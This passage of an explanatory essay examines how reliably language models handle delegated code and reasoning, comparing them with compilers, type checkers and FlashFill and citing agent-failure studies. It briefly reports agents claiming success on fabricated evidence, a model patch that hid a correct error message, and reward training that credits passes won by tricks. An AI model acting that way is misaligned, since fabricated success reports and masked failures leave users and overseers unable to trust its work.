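# Delegating code and other abstract reasoning to language models: where reliability breaks down

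## What is delegated, and how a language model does the work

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which pieces of text are likely to come next. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of existing writing well. Code is also text, so a model can write it. Since GitHub Copilot added a model to code editors in 2021, programmers have used models first to finish lines of code and later to carry out whole tasks.

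Delegation means giving a system a task and relying on the result without redoing the work. A person who checks every line of a model's code against the program's requirements delegates little more than the typing, while someone who accepts the code after reading a two-sentence summary also delegates the reasoning. People now delegate reasoning this way for software changes, mathematical proofs, readings of contracts and statutes, data analysis and research plans. The process is easiest to see in software, where agents log every step and anyone can run the result.

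### From text to code, one token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step the model processes all the text so far (the request, any files in view and its own output) and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it samples one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A twenty-line function takes a couple of hundred steps. No step erases an earlier token, so the model can correct a mistake only by adding more text, and an early wrong choice affects what follows.

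A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, a token whose original probability is p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model writing a loop condition gives "<" a probability of 70% and "<=" 30%. The probability of "<" rises to about 74% at T = 0.8 and to nearly 99% at T = 0.2. If "<" is correct, "<=" makes the loop run once too often, so sampling alone can determine whether the program is correct.

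Small chances of choosing a different token add up over a long text. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs would choose it every time. Two runs on the same request therefore usually differ somewhere, though often harmlessly, such as in a variable name. A compiler, by contrast, translates the same source file the same way each time. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but some can remain because rounding in the arithmetic may depend on how a busy server groups its requests.

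Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much a model's success depends on which answer is sampled. Their benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, has 164 small Python problems. Each comes with several unit tests, which are short programs that run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. On one problem, adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, a single attempt passed with probability 0.17, so ten independent attempts would include a success about 84% of the time.

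Someone still has to pick out the good attempt. Chen and colleagues had an improved version of Codex make 100 attempts at each problem. It solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests to choose an attempt, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had given the highest average log-probability. Codex is long obsolete, but current models still write by repeated sampling, and a high probability is still weaker evidence that code is correct than a passed test.

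A model trained to predict existing code learns to write code like the code people have written, including the mistakes. Developers now add a training stage in which a program grades the model's attempts. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the program runs tests on each or compares a numerical answer with the known one. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that led to a pass. Researchers call this reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler, related method. They trained a model further on correctly implemented functions only, which raised its single-attempt score from 28.8% to 37.7%. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits such as running the tests before answering, because a program can grade the outcome of a long chain of actions. But the program checks only whether an attempt passes, so one that passes by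 luck or by a trick gets the same reward as a sound one.

### One bug report, step by step

A coding agent is a language model that other software, the scaffold, runs in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of possible actions. The model writes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold carries it out and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next action.

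In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced where such runs go wrong. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Two people independently labelled each of 1,184 failed runs, starting from another model's draft, and marked the decisive error, the one that determined the failure.

Their categories fit an invented example. A firm's bookkeeping program shows tax of $0.31 on an invoice, but the spreadsheet it exports shows $0.30. A clerk writes, "Tax in the export is a cent off, please fix."

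The agent starts in the repository, which holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. It searches for "tax" and "export" and opens two files. The invoice code adds up the lines and rounds the tax once, while the export code rounds the tax on each line and then adds. For three items at $1.04 with 10% tax, the first method gives 31 cents of tax and the second gives 30. But the agent has seen only the files it opened, and a third file may set the rounding rule by country. If the agent proceeds as though no such file exists, it acts on a false premise, an unverified assumption about the task or its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues classified 30.7% of decisive errors as false premises, more than in any other category. In one of their runs, the command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the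 wrong folder before an error message appeared at step 23.

The model then interprets the complaint. It could remove the discrepancy by changing the export to match the invoice or the invoice to match the export. The first option fits the clerk's sentence better, but the sentence doesn't establish which figure the law requires. The model can also overlook written requirements at this point, such as a note in the repository that forbids changes to issued invoices. Neglect of a stated requirement made up 14.9% of decisive errors.

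The agent then writes a patch, a proposed change to existing code that lists the lines to delete and insert. Errors at this step can come from not knowing the subject or tool well enough, or from executing a sound strategy badly. For example, Python's built-in rounding function rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, so 12.5 becomes 12, which is wrong if a tax office requires halves to be rounded up. Gaps in knowledge accounted for 24.0% of decisive errors, and poor execution for another 8.8%.

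With the patch in place, the agent runs the test suite, the project's whole collection of tests. Suppose the only tax test uses an invoice with a single line. It passes under both rounding rules, so passing doesn't show whether the patch fixed the bug. An informative message helps only if the agent reads it correctly. One agent in the study got a message that "sudo", a program that grants administrator rights, did not exist on the machine. It proceeded as though it lacked permission and set up the required directory in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues class this as another false premise. They attribute 4.4% of decisive errors to plain misreading of output and 4.1% to continuing despite contrary evidence.

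The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of taking another action, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that this message matches the state of the code. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, and most of the fabrication began after the run was past recovery. A silent failure is a wrong result presented as finished work, with no crash, warning or expressed doubt. The bookkeeping case ends in a silent failure if the agent changed the invoices when the law required them to stay as they were. The two totals agree and the tests pass, but the firm charges the wrong tax.

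Failed runs tend to go wrong well before the error becomes visible. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and the first visible sign of it around step 16. Successful runs also contained mistakes, and 71% of them recovered from at least one. The two groups differed in their response to warning signs, with 92% of successful runs reacting to at least one error signal in time, compared with 37% of failed runs.

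These models date from 2025 and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the pairing of model and scaffold. Newer models do much better. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes its own use of the Claude models it develops. It reports a 76% success rate on the most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by a Claude model. The study's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how many errors a current agent makes, though they show fairly well where errors enter.

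### Suggestion, draft, unattended action

How much of the model's work a person sees depends on how the task is delegated. In the lightest form of delegation, the model suggests a line of code in the editor or a snippet in a chat window, and the programmer accepts or rejects it before it has any effect.

An agent that prepares a draft for review goes through the whole loop alone and submits its patch as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared repository. Colleagues can read and comment on the proposal before they merge it into the project or reject it.

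In unattended action, the agent's steps take effect before anyone has reviewed them. It may merge its own patch, restart a server or set other agents to work, so it can do more damage. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time, steps that a reviewer who read only the fix would not have seen. It found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

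Work delegated as a draft for review can gradually become unattended action without anyone deciding that it should. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's work on its coding agent Claude Code, said in January that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). In an eight-hour day, he would have had under 18 minutes for each of the 27, including the time to write instructions. Anthropic also uses Claude to review proposed changes automatically before they merge, so part of the review is delegated too.

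### How much of the code models write

At the leading laboratories, models write most of the code. Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines it merged to production as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said "90%-plus", according to TechSpot, and the company explains that its leaders' higher estimates include scripts and experimental code. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same month that models author or co-author a share of its code similar to Anthropic's. The companies measure different things, and each sells the models it is measuring, but no plausible correction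 to these figures would mean that humans still type most of the code there.

Nobody has a comparable number for ordinary firms. The nearest first-hand source is GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the platform that hosts much of the world's software. More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That is 110 million drafts in a month. The count includes hobby projects as well as company projects, and it doesn't measure how much of each draft survived.

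An outside check gives a lower figure. Amplifying (2026), a research group that looks for marks left by coding agents, found Claude Code's mark on 16.9% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, more than all other agents' marks combined. The group calls this a minimum because one common way of merging removes the mark. Its sample also excludes private repositories, which GitHub's totals generally include. Survey figures fall in between. Developers at more than 500 organisations told DX, a vendor of developer analytics, that models wrote about 30% of their merged code in early 2026, but this figure is self-reported.

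Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have better data on a different quantity. They followed 718 firms through logs of coding activity up to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted later or never. Tools that suggest code raised the number of lines written by an estimated 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents raised it by 30%, and pull requests by 23%. There was no clear increase in completed tasks, and the estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to code review. Their data end before the surge that GitHub recorded from about June, so the present effect could be larger.

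### Reasoning work beyond code

Models do other reasoning work, such as data analysis, in the same way, generating one token at a time and often working in the same loop. Rao said that Claude produces financial statements at Anthropic and can generate the company's monthly financial review, TechSpot reported.

Language models can also plan research, within limits. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings with one another. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000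 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Models are weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a detour. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But these moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

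Mathematicians delegate proofs, and lawyers delegate the reading of statutes and contracts. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step. A lawyer who asks whether a tax statute requires rounding on each line of an invoice or only on the total has no such program. The lawyer has to weigh the model's answer against the statute's wording, earlier rulings and opposing arguments.

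## How compilers and other narrow tools fail, and how language models differ

A narrow tool, such as a compiler or the small program that checks a formal proof, is built for one defined job. Its input language has exact rules, so it can reject anything that breaks them. It has a stated contract that defines what counts as a correct output for each valid input, and a known domain where that contract applies. Programmers rely on narrow tools all day, and few ever read what a compiler produces. People who want to stop reading model-written code often cite this habit. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on how narrow tools fail, which they do more often than their reputation suggests.

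### Compilers

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code, which a processor runs. Researchers call its contract semantic preservation: the machine code must behave as the source code prescribes. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives an exact definition. A program's behaviour is everything an outsider can observe, including its inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one, and let S ⇓ B mean that S can run with behaviour B. The compiler preserves meaning if

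S is safe ⇒ for every B, (C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

where "safe" means that S cannot go wrong. In words, the compiled program does only things that the source program allows.

The formula leaves the compiler some freedom. The C standard lets it evaluate a function's arguments in any order, so one program can have several correct translations. If the source program can go wrong, the formula requires nothing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, any of which makes a program meaningless. The formula also omits timing. Cryptographic code must take the same time on every input, because an attacker can work out secrets from the delays. According to *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post from the security firm Trail of Bits, programmers had no good way to make a compiler respect that requirement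 until very recently.

When a compiler crashes or prints an error, the programmer knows about it. A miscompilation is worse because the compiler produces a program that does the wrong thing, with no warning. Yang and colleagues built a tool called Csmith to look for both kinds of failure. It generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so that each has a single correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers they printed. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler had miscompiled the program.

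"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They include 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, treated 1 as greater than 255 when the numbers had different one-byte types. But wrong code was rare in an experiment with a million random programs, occurring about 0.005% of the time with the newest version of GCC and 0.0002% with the newest LLVM. Those programs were also unusual, because Csmith deliberately combines language features in ways that people seldom do.

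Compilers still have plenty of bugs. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to test ptxas, Nvidia's low-level compiler for its graphics chips. Within three days they had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, some of which probably shared a cause. Agents that only read LLVM's source code then reported a bug every four minutes in the part that generates code for AMD's chips. Some of the reports were false alarms and many were minor, but one bug could in rare cases corrupt data by splitting an indivisible write into two. Most programmers will never encounter these bugs, because ordinary code follows paths through the compiler that millions of other programs have already tested.

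CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning. Its developers wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step. Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too. One function tested whether −1 was at most a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version wrongly returned "false". That bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the proof did not cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on a number that had to fit in 16 bits. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the oversized numbers. The researchers found optimiser bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. After about six years of processor time, Csmith could not make the newest development version produce wrong code.

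Later bugs also appeared where the proof depends on something outside it. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists two instructions whose formal descriptions omitted that they overwrite certain registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a program for which CompCert reserved three bytes instead of four because it looked up the wrong one of two variables with the same name. A proof can show that the compiler matches a formal description of C, but people still have to judge whether that description matches the C standard, which is written in English.

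Engineers who depend on CompCert plan around these limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome builds software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram, and a generator turns it into C. A separate verifier then compares every block and connection in the C code with the diagram. The verifier shares no source code with the generator, because a fault in shared code could make it miss the generator's errors. CompCert compiles the code only after the verifier has passed it, and Framatome avoids all of CompCert's unproved extensions.

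### Type checkers

A type checker sorts the values in a program into kinds, such as whole numbers, text and dates, and rejects a program that might use one kind where another belongs. If the type system is sound, a program that passes will never multiply a customer's name by a tax rate. This guarantee covers only the kinds of values. In the bookkeeping example, both ways of rounding the tax produce numbers, so a type checker accepts either.

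A type checker typically fails by rejecting a correct program. No checker for a general-purpose language can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one, so designers choose to reject some safe ones. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a function that returns a number when its input holds a number, and a true-or-false value when its input holds one of those. Coq accepts the function, but OCaml, the language into which CompCert's developers translate their Coq code, rejects a direct translation. The translator therefore inserts an unsafe cast, which turns off the check at that point. The rejection was visible and took only some effort to work around, whereas a mistaken cast could go unnoticed until the program misbehaved.

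A checker can also accept something it should reject. Coq checks proofs by checking types, and Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. One bug, involving types with more than 255 variants, let users prove a false statement. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that anyone would trigger such a bug by accident and get a faulty compiler past both inspection and testing.

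### FlashFill

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, has a much looser contract. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and Excel fills in the rest "when it senses a pattern" (Microsoft, *Enable Flash Fill in Excel*). *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) explains the method. The tool has a small programming language for text, with operations such as cutting out part of a string, joining pieces and repeating a step. It searches for programs in this language that reproduce the user's examples, ranks simpler and more general ones higher, and runs the top one on the other rows.

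A few examples rarely single out one program. Mayer, Soares and colleagues report in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* that as many as 10^30 programs can fit. Gulwani gives an example from an Excel help forum, where a user wanted to pull phone numbers out of messy lines. In the first line the number followed a square bracket, so an expert supplied a program that took the 12 characters after the bracket. The next line had no bracket, so the expert wrote a second program that found the first hyphen and took three characters before it and eight after. But in another line "GEDA-MARY 100MG" came before the phone number, and this program would extract "EDA-MARY 100". A third program, which looked for groups of three, three and four characters with hyphens between them, worked on the whole sheet. Each program fitted every example the expert had seen when writing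 it. Gulwani designed the tool to take the expert's place, and it has the same problem.

FlashFill usually gives no warning when it makes a mistake. Jelen (2022), in *Flash Fill Was Not Perfect*, describes a list of names in which it added a stray period for people without a middle initial. Mayer and colleagues quote the Excel author John Walkenbach, who warned of exceptions "that you don't notice unless you examine the results very carefully".

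Because the language is small, the tool can keep a compact record of all the programs that fit the user's examples, run them on every row and highlight the rows where they disagree. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes prototypes that do this. In a system built by Mayer and colleagues, the user chooses which of two results is right. In their study of 29 people, this reduced errors in extracting data from text files without taking longer. A language model has no such record. Someone can sample ten answers and compare them, but the ten may not include a reading of the request that the model rarely produces.

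### The argument from determinism

FlashFill's published method involves no random choices, yet its users still have to check the results. That sits badly with the most common explanation of why people can trust compilers and can't trust language models. Trail of Bits makes the case at length, and Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, made a related one earlier. Set out in steps, it runs:

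1. People can rely on a translation they haven't read only if it preserves the meaning of the original.
2. A tool reliably preserves meaning only if the same input always gives the same output.
3. Compilers satisfy this condition.
4. Language models don't, since the same request can produce different code on each run.
5. So people can't rely on unread model output as they rely on compiled code.

The claim about models is true of most services today, but engineers can change that. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* deals with the variation that remains at temperature zero. *The Unseen Variable* recounts that the company ran one prompt 1,000 times on an open model and got 80 different texts. After its engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that server load no longer affected the result, all 1,000 were identical. The claim about compilers isn't strictly true either.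 Monniaux and Boulmé suspect that CompCert's register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, might give different answers if it ran twice on the same function.

The main error is to assume that preserving meaning requires repeatable output. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* tests this assumption with two imagined tools. The first is a compiler that assigns registers at random, so each build produces different machine code but behaves as the source prescribes. This compiler satisfies Leroy's formula, which compares behaviours and does not require two runs to give the same file. Programmers could still ignore the machine code it produces.

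The other imagined tool is a language model with all randomness removed. If it responds to the clerk's complaint about the tax with a patch that wrongly changes the invoices, it will write the same patch every time it is given that complaint. Determinism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

Engineers who have to justify their trust in a compiler give other reasons. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that relies on the compiler Clang to verify automatically generated C code. The tool's developers accept the risk of relying on Clang because it is well tested and the generated code uses a well-understood subset of C.

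Repeatability is still useful. Loukides points out that a programmer can't debug a program that changes with every attempt to fix it. Programmers get around this by saving the generated code and editing it instead of regenerating it from the prompt. Randomness also does more harm in a tool with bugs than in the imagined correct compiler, since a fault might appear in one build and vanish in the next. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't answer Loukides's other objection, that rewording a prompt can change the whole program. Changing a line of source code also changes what the compiler produces, but the programmer can work out from the rules of the language what the new program will do.

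### Semantics, and Haldar's reply

*Nondeterminism's not the problem* also uses those rules to make a stronger argument, that programming languages have semantics and prompts don't. The Java specification runs to 892 pages, and if a compiled program departs from it, the compiler has a bug that somebody can fix. No document defines which behaviours the clerk's sentence, "Tax in the export is a cent off, please fix", allows, so in Leroy's terms S ⇓ B has no definite meaning when S is that sentence. The model has to guess, and semantic preservation can't test the guess until someone writes a specification.

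This argument seems right, but it applies only to requests in ordinary language. If the input is itself a program, it has defined semantics, and the open question is whether the model's output is faithful to them. We can check this without trusting the model. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler can offer the same guarantee as a proved one if a proved validator compares each output with its source and rejects any pair it can't confirm. The result doesn't depend on how the compiler works, so in principle the compiler could be a language model, even one sampled at high temperature. The hard part is building the validator, which has to cover both languages and will sometimes reject correct translations.

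Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* defends the comparison with compilers on different grounds. Haldar argues that engineers routinely build reliable systems out of unreliable parts, and that computers already contain many unpredictable ones. A garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs, runs at unpredictable times, and parallel threads take turns in an order that changes from run to run. Haldar thinks developers can manage a model in the same way, with detailed specifications, tests and human feedback.

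This answers the determinism argument, but it is a weaker answer to the argument from semantics. A garbage collector may run at any moment, but programmers can depend on it never to reclaim memory that the program still uses. Threads may interleave in many orders, and programmers use locks to rule out the harmful ones. In both cases, the behavior is unpredictable only within limits that programmers can rely on. Haldar also mentions outside libraries that change without warning, which are closer to language models. Developers cope with those by staying on one version and rerunning their tests when they update, so they supply some of the guarantees themselves.

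Haldar's remedies for models require the same work, and they cover only what the specification and the tests cover. In the bookkeeping example, an agent could run the single-line tax test after every edit and still deliver code that calculates the wrong tax.

### A C function in Python

Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all since superseded, to translate a C function into Python. The function takes an integer n and returns n + 1, and nothing in its wording is vague. All three models wrote a Python function that takes n and returns n + 1.

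A C integer of this type usually has 32 bits, so the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647. Given that number, the Python function returns 2,147,483,648, because Python's integers grow as needed. In the C function, the result doesn't fit. This is signed overflow, one of the 191 undefined behaviours. Compiled code often returns −2,147,483,648, because the next bit pattern represents the most negative number, but programmers can't count on it. Yang and colleagues noted that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler could produce that negative number and also treat "x + 1 is greater than x" as always true.

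Trail of Bits concludes that the translation changed the program's meaning and that none of the models noticed, but the translation is acceptable under the C standard and Leroy's formula. The two functions agree for every n below the maximum. At the maximum, the C program goes wrong, so the formula doesn't constrain the translation, and the C standard would also let a compiler produce any result.

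GCC has an option that makes signed overflow wrap around to the negative number. If a project uses it, the verdict is reversed, because the C function then has a definite result at the maximum and the Python function gets it wrong. Nothing in the function shows whether the project uses the option. That information is in a build file or in the memory of the person who wrote the code.

C leaves no such doubt about unsigned integers. A 32-bit one runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and adding one to the largest value must give 0. (Trail of Bits mentions a compiler that "wraps to zero", which fits unsigned integers but not the signed one in its example.) A faithful Python version must return the remainder of n + 1 after division by 2^32, because plain n + 1 would be wrong for the largest value. Both versions would pass a test suite that never tries that value.

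Comparing the three models' answers would not have prompted anyone to check for overflow, because the answers were identical. Csmith depends on compilers making different mistakes, and Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program.

### Visible failures and lasting repairs

Trail of Bits also describes a case in which a model made a failure harder to see. Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code, stopped with an error, and the developer running it asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the error to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and submitted a long patch that rewrote it. The error disappeared, but Vendetect then returned no results. The actual cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the Mac's file system could not distinguish. Git, the program that manages the files' history,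 had correctly reported this in the error that Claude's patch removed. It took a reviewer and a failing set of tests to expose the mistake.

Repairs to a narrow tool tend to last, even if a model wrote the tool. A team at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, for more than $20,000, according to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). An early test found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, then looked for more miscompilations with a second program generator, cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each generator found no more miscompilations.

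Regehr expects further bugs in the parts of C that the generators don't cover. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that the compiler did very poorly at detecting incorrect C. But each of the 11 repairs now applies to every program compiled with the new version. If people instead asked a model to translate each C program afresh, correcting one translation would not improve the next. The model's developers could retrain it, but as Loukides notes, an updated model is likely to write completely different code. For a recurring job, it therefore makes sense to have the model write a tool once, and then to test and repair that tool.

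| | Compiler | Type checker | FlashFill | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Compiled code does only what the source allows | Accepted programs don't mix up kinds of value | Results match the user's examples | None, unless the user supplies a specification and a check |
| **Domain limits** | A published language standard, minus undefined behaviour | Type errors only, and only where no cast bypasses the check | A small, fixed language of text operations | No fixed boundary; it will attempt almost any request |
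| **Visibility of failure** | Often a crash or error; miscompilations are silent but rare | Rejections are visible; bad casts and checker bugs can be silent | Mostly silent; a wrong row can look like a right one | Often silent; wrong code can run and come with a confident explanation |
| **Repeatability** | Very high, though not perfect | Very high | High for the same examples and data | Usually varies between runs, and changes with wording and model version |
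| **Does fixing one bug fix its class?** | Usually, for everyone who installs the new version | Usually, for everyone who installs the new version | A user's correction can fix similar rows in that sheet | No; correcting one answer leaves the model as it was, and retraining has uncertain effects |

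## What separates abstract reasoning from boilerplate

Language models will attempt almost any request, so people have to decide what to delegate to them. A common rule is to let the model write boilerplate and leave abstract reasoning to people. Boilerplate is code whose form is largely set by convention and that has many near copies. Abstract reasoning is harder to define, and the rule is of little use without a definition.

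Four cases make the rival definitions easier to compare. The firm with the bookkeeping program wants a web form where customers can change their billing address. Its program also has a race condition, a timing bug that sometimes gives two invoices the same number when two clerks issue them at the same moment. A mathematician wants a proof of a new theorem. A laboratory head wants to know which research direction to pursue for the next two years. Most people would call the form boilerplate and the last two cases abstract reasoning, and would hesitate over the race condition. A good definition should account for those judgements and, if the rule is to guide delegation, also predict where models fail.

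### How abstract the specification is

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) proposes grading how hard a request is, using attributes that engineers already use for formal specifications. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues made the proposal while assessing the risks of Codex at OpenAI. They objected that existing measures looked only at the generated code. One counts the independent paths through a program, and another describes how its running time grows with the input, but neither shows how hard the request was.

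In their scheme, a high-level requirement states what a system is meant to do but not how to build it, while lower-level requirements follow from design decisions. For example, "Customers can keep their billing details up to date" is a high-level requirement, and "A form with five fields that rejects a postcode of the wrong length" is a lower-level one. A programmer or model given only the first has to derive something like the second before writing any code. More programs could satisfy a request that is further from the code.

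Codex did best on tasks that fit in one function or module. It struggled when a task needed several modules and the model had to choose the architecture, and the requirements for an aircraft were far beyond it. Newer models are no longer limited in this way. The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote is a large program with many interacting parts. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

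If we define abstract reasoning by how abstract the request is, we misclassify two of the four cases. The one-sentence request for an address form is high-level, but the work is routine because thousands of firms have already made the same design decisions. Conversely, Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is specified exactly in one line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

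The software writer kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, uses this to argue against reading too much into mathematical successes. A theorem statement is already a rigorous specification, and mathematicians have audited the famous ones for decades. In most other work, somebody has to write the specification first, which can take more work than the implementation. kruer's example is processor design, where projects anecdotally employ about three times as many specification and validation engineers as designers. An abstract request therefore adds work to delegation, because someone must settle the missing details, but convention may be enough to settle them.

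Khlaaf and colleagues' own results are also evidence against their proposal. They found that, within a single module, Codex's success depended largely on how much relevant training data existed, and much less on how abstract or concise the request was.

### How much interacting state the task involves

Khlaaf and colleagues also listed attributes of the reasoning a request requires. Most concern state, meaning the values a program's variables hold at a given moment.

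The simplest difference is variable interdependence. An invoice total depends on the line prices, the discount, the tax rate and the rounding rule, and changing one can change how the others should affect the total. Codex could handle two or three related variables. With four or more, it often failed to track how they determined the result, even when the request was short, and especially when it was unusual.

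Temporal reasoning covers a program's past and future states. Safety properties require that a bad state, such as a division by zero, never occurs, while liveness properties require that the program eventually reaches a desired state, such as the end of a loop. Codex could enforce simple properties of both kinds, but on more complex and unfamiliar requests it produced wrong code or no code.

Codex failed completely at concurrency, in which several processes run at once, and the invoice bug shows why it is hard. Suppose each clerk's process reads the last invoice number and then writes the next one. Two processes with two steps each can interleave in six orders. In four of these, both processes read the same last number and issue a duplicate. The invoices get different numbers only in the two orders where one process finishes before the other starts. For two processes with n steps each, the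 number of orders is (2n)!/(n!)², which is 184,756 when n is 10. Adding a third process of the same length raises it to about 5.5 trillion.

Nobody can examine those orders one at a time. A programmer instead makes the read and the write atomic, so that no other process can act between them, and then argues that no order can produce a duplicate. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which makes other processes wait. But then a process might wait forever, so concurrent systems also need fairness conditions. Weak fairness requires that a process which is almost always able to run does run infinitely often. Strong fairness extends this to a process that becomes able to run infinitely often but keeps getting blocked in between. Absolute fairness requires every process to run infinitely often. In Khlaaf and colleagues' trials, Codex failed every task that needed fairness, atomicity or synchronisation.

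Hyperproperties are rules about several runs of a program compared with one another. The main example is noninterference, which keeps secrets from leaking. Let P(h, l) be the output that an ordinary user sees when the secret input is h and the public input is l. Noninterference requires

P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l.

A leak shows up only as a difference between two runs, so a single run can't show that a program breaks this rule. Codex couldn't reliably write even the building blocks of such programs.

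Current models handle these attributes much better than Codex, which couldn't produce atomic code. Lebar's agents, for example, found a split write in LLVM, which is an atomicity failure in code someone else wrote.

The amount of state to track explains why the race condition feels harder than the form. It explains the difficulty of the research direction less well, because that involves few variables that anyone could list. A proof may also depend on one idea and require keeping track of almost nothing else. Conversely, a compiler tracks thousands of variables by fixed rules, and few people would call that abstract reasoning.

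### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known experiment on this question. It tested models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023.

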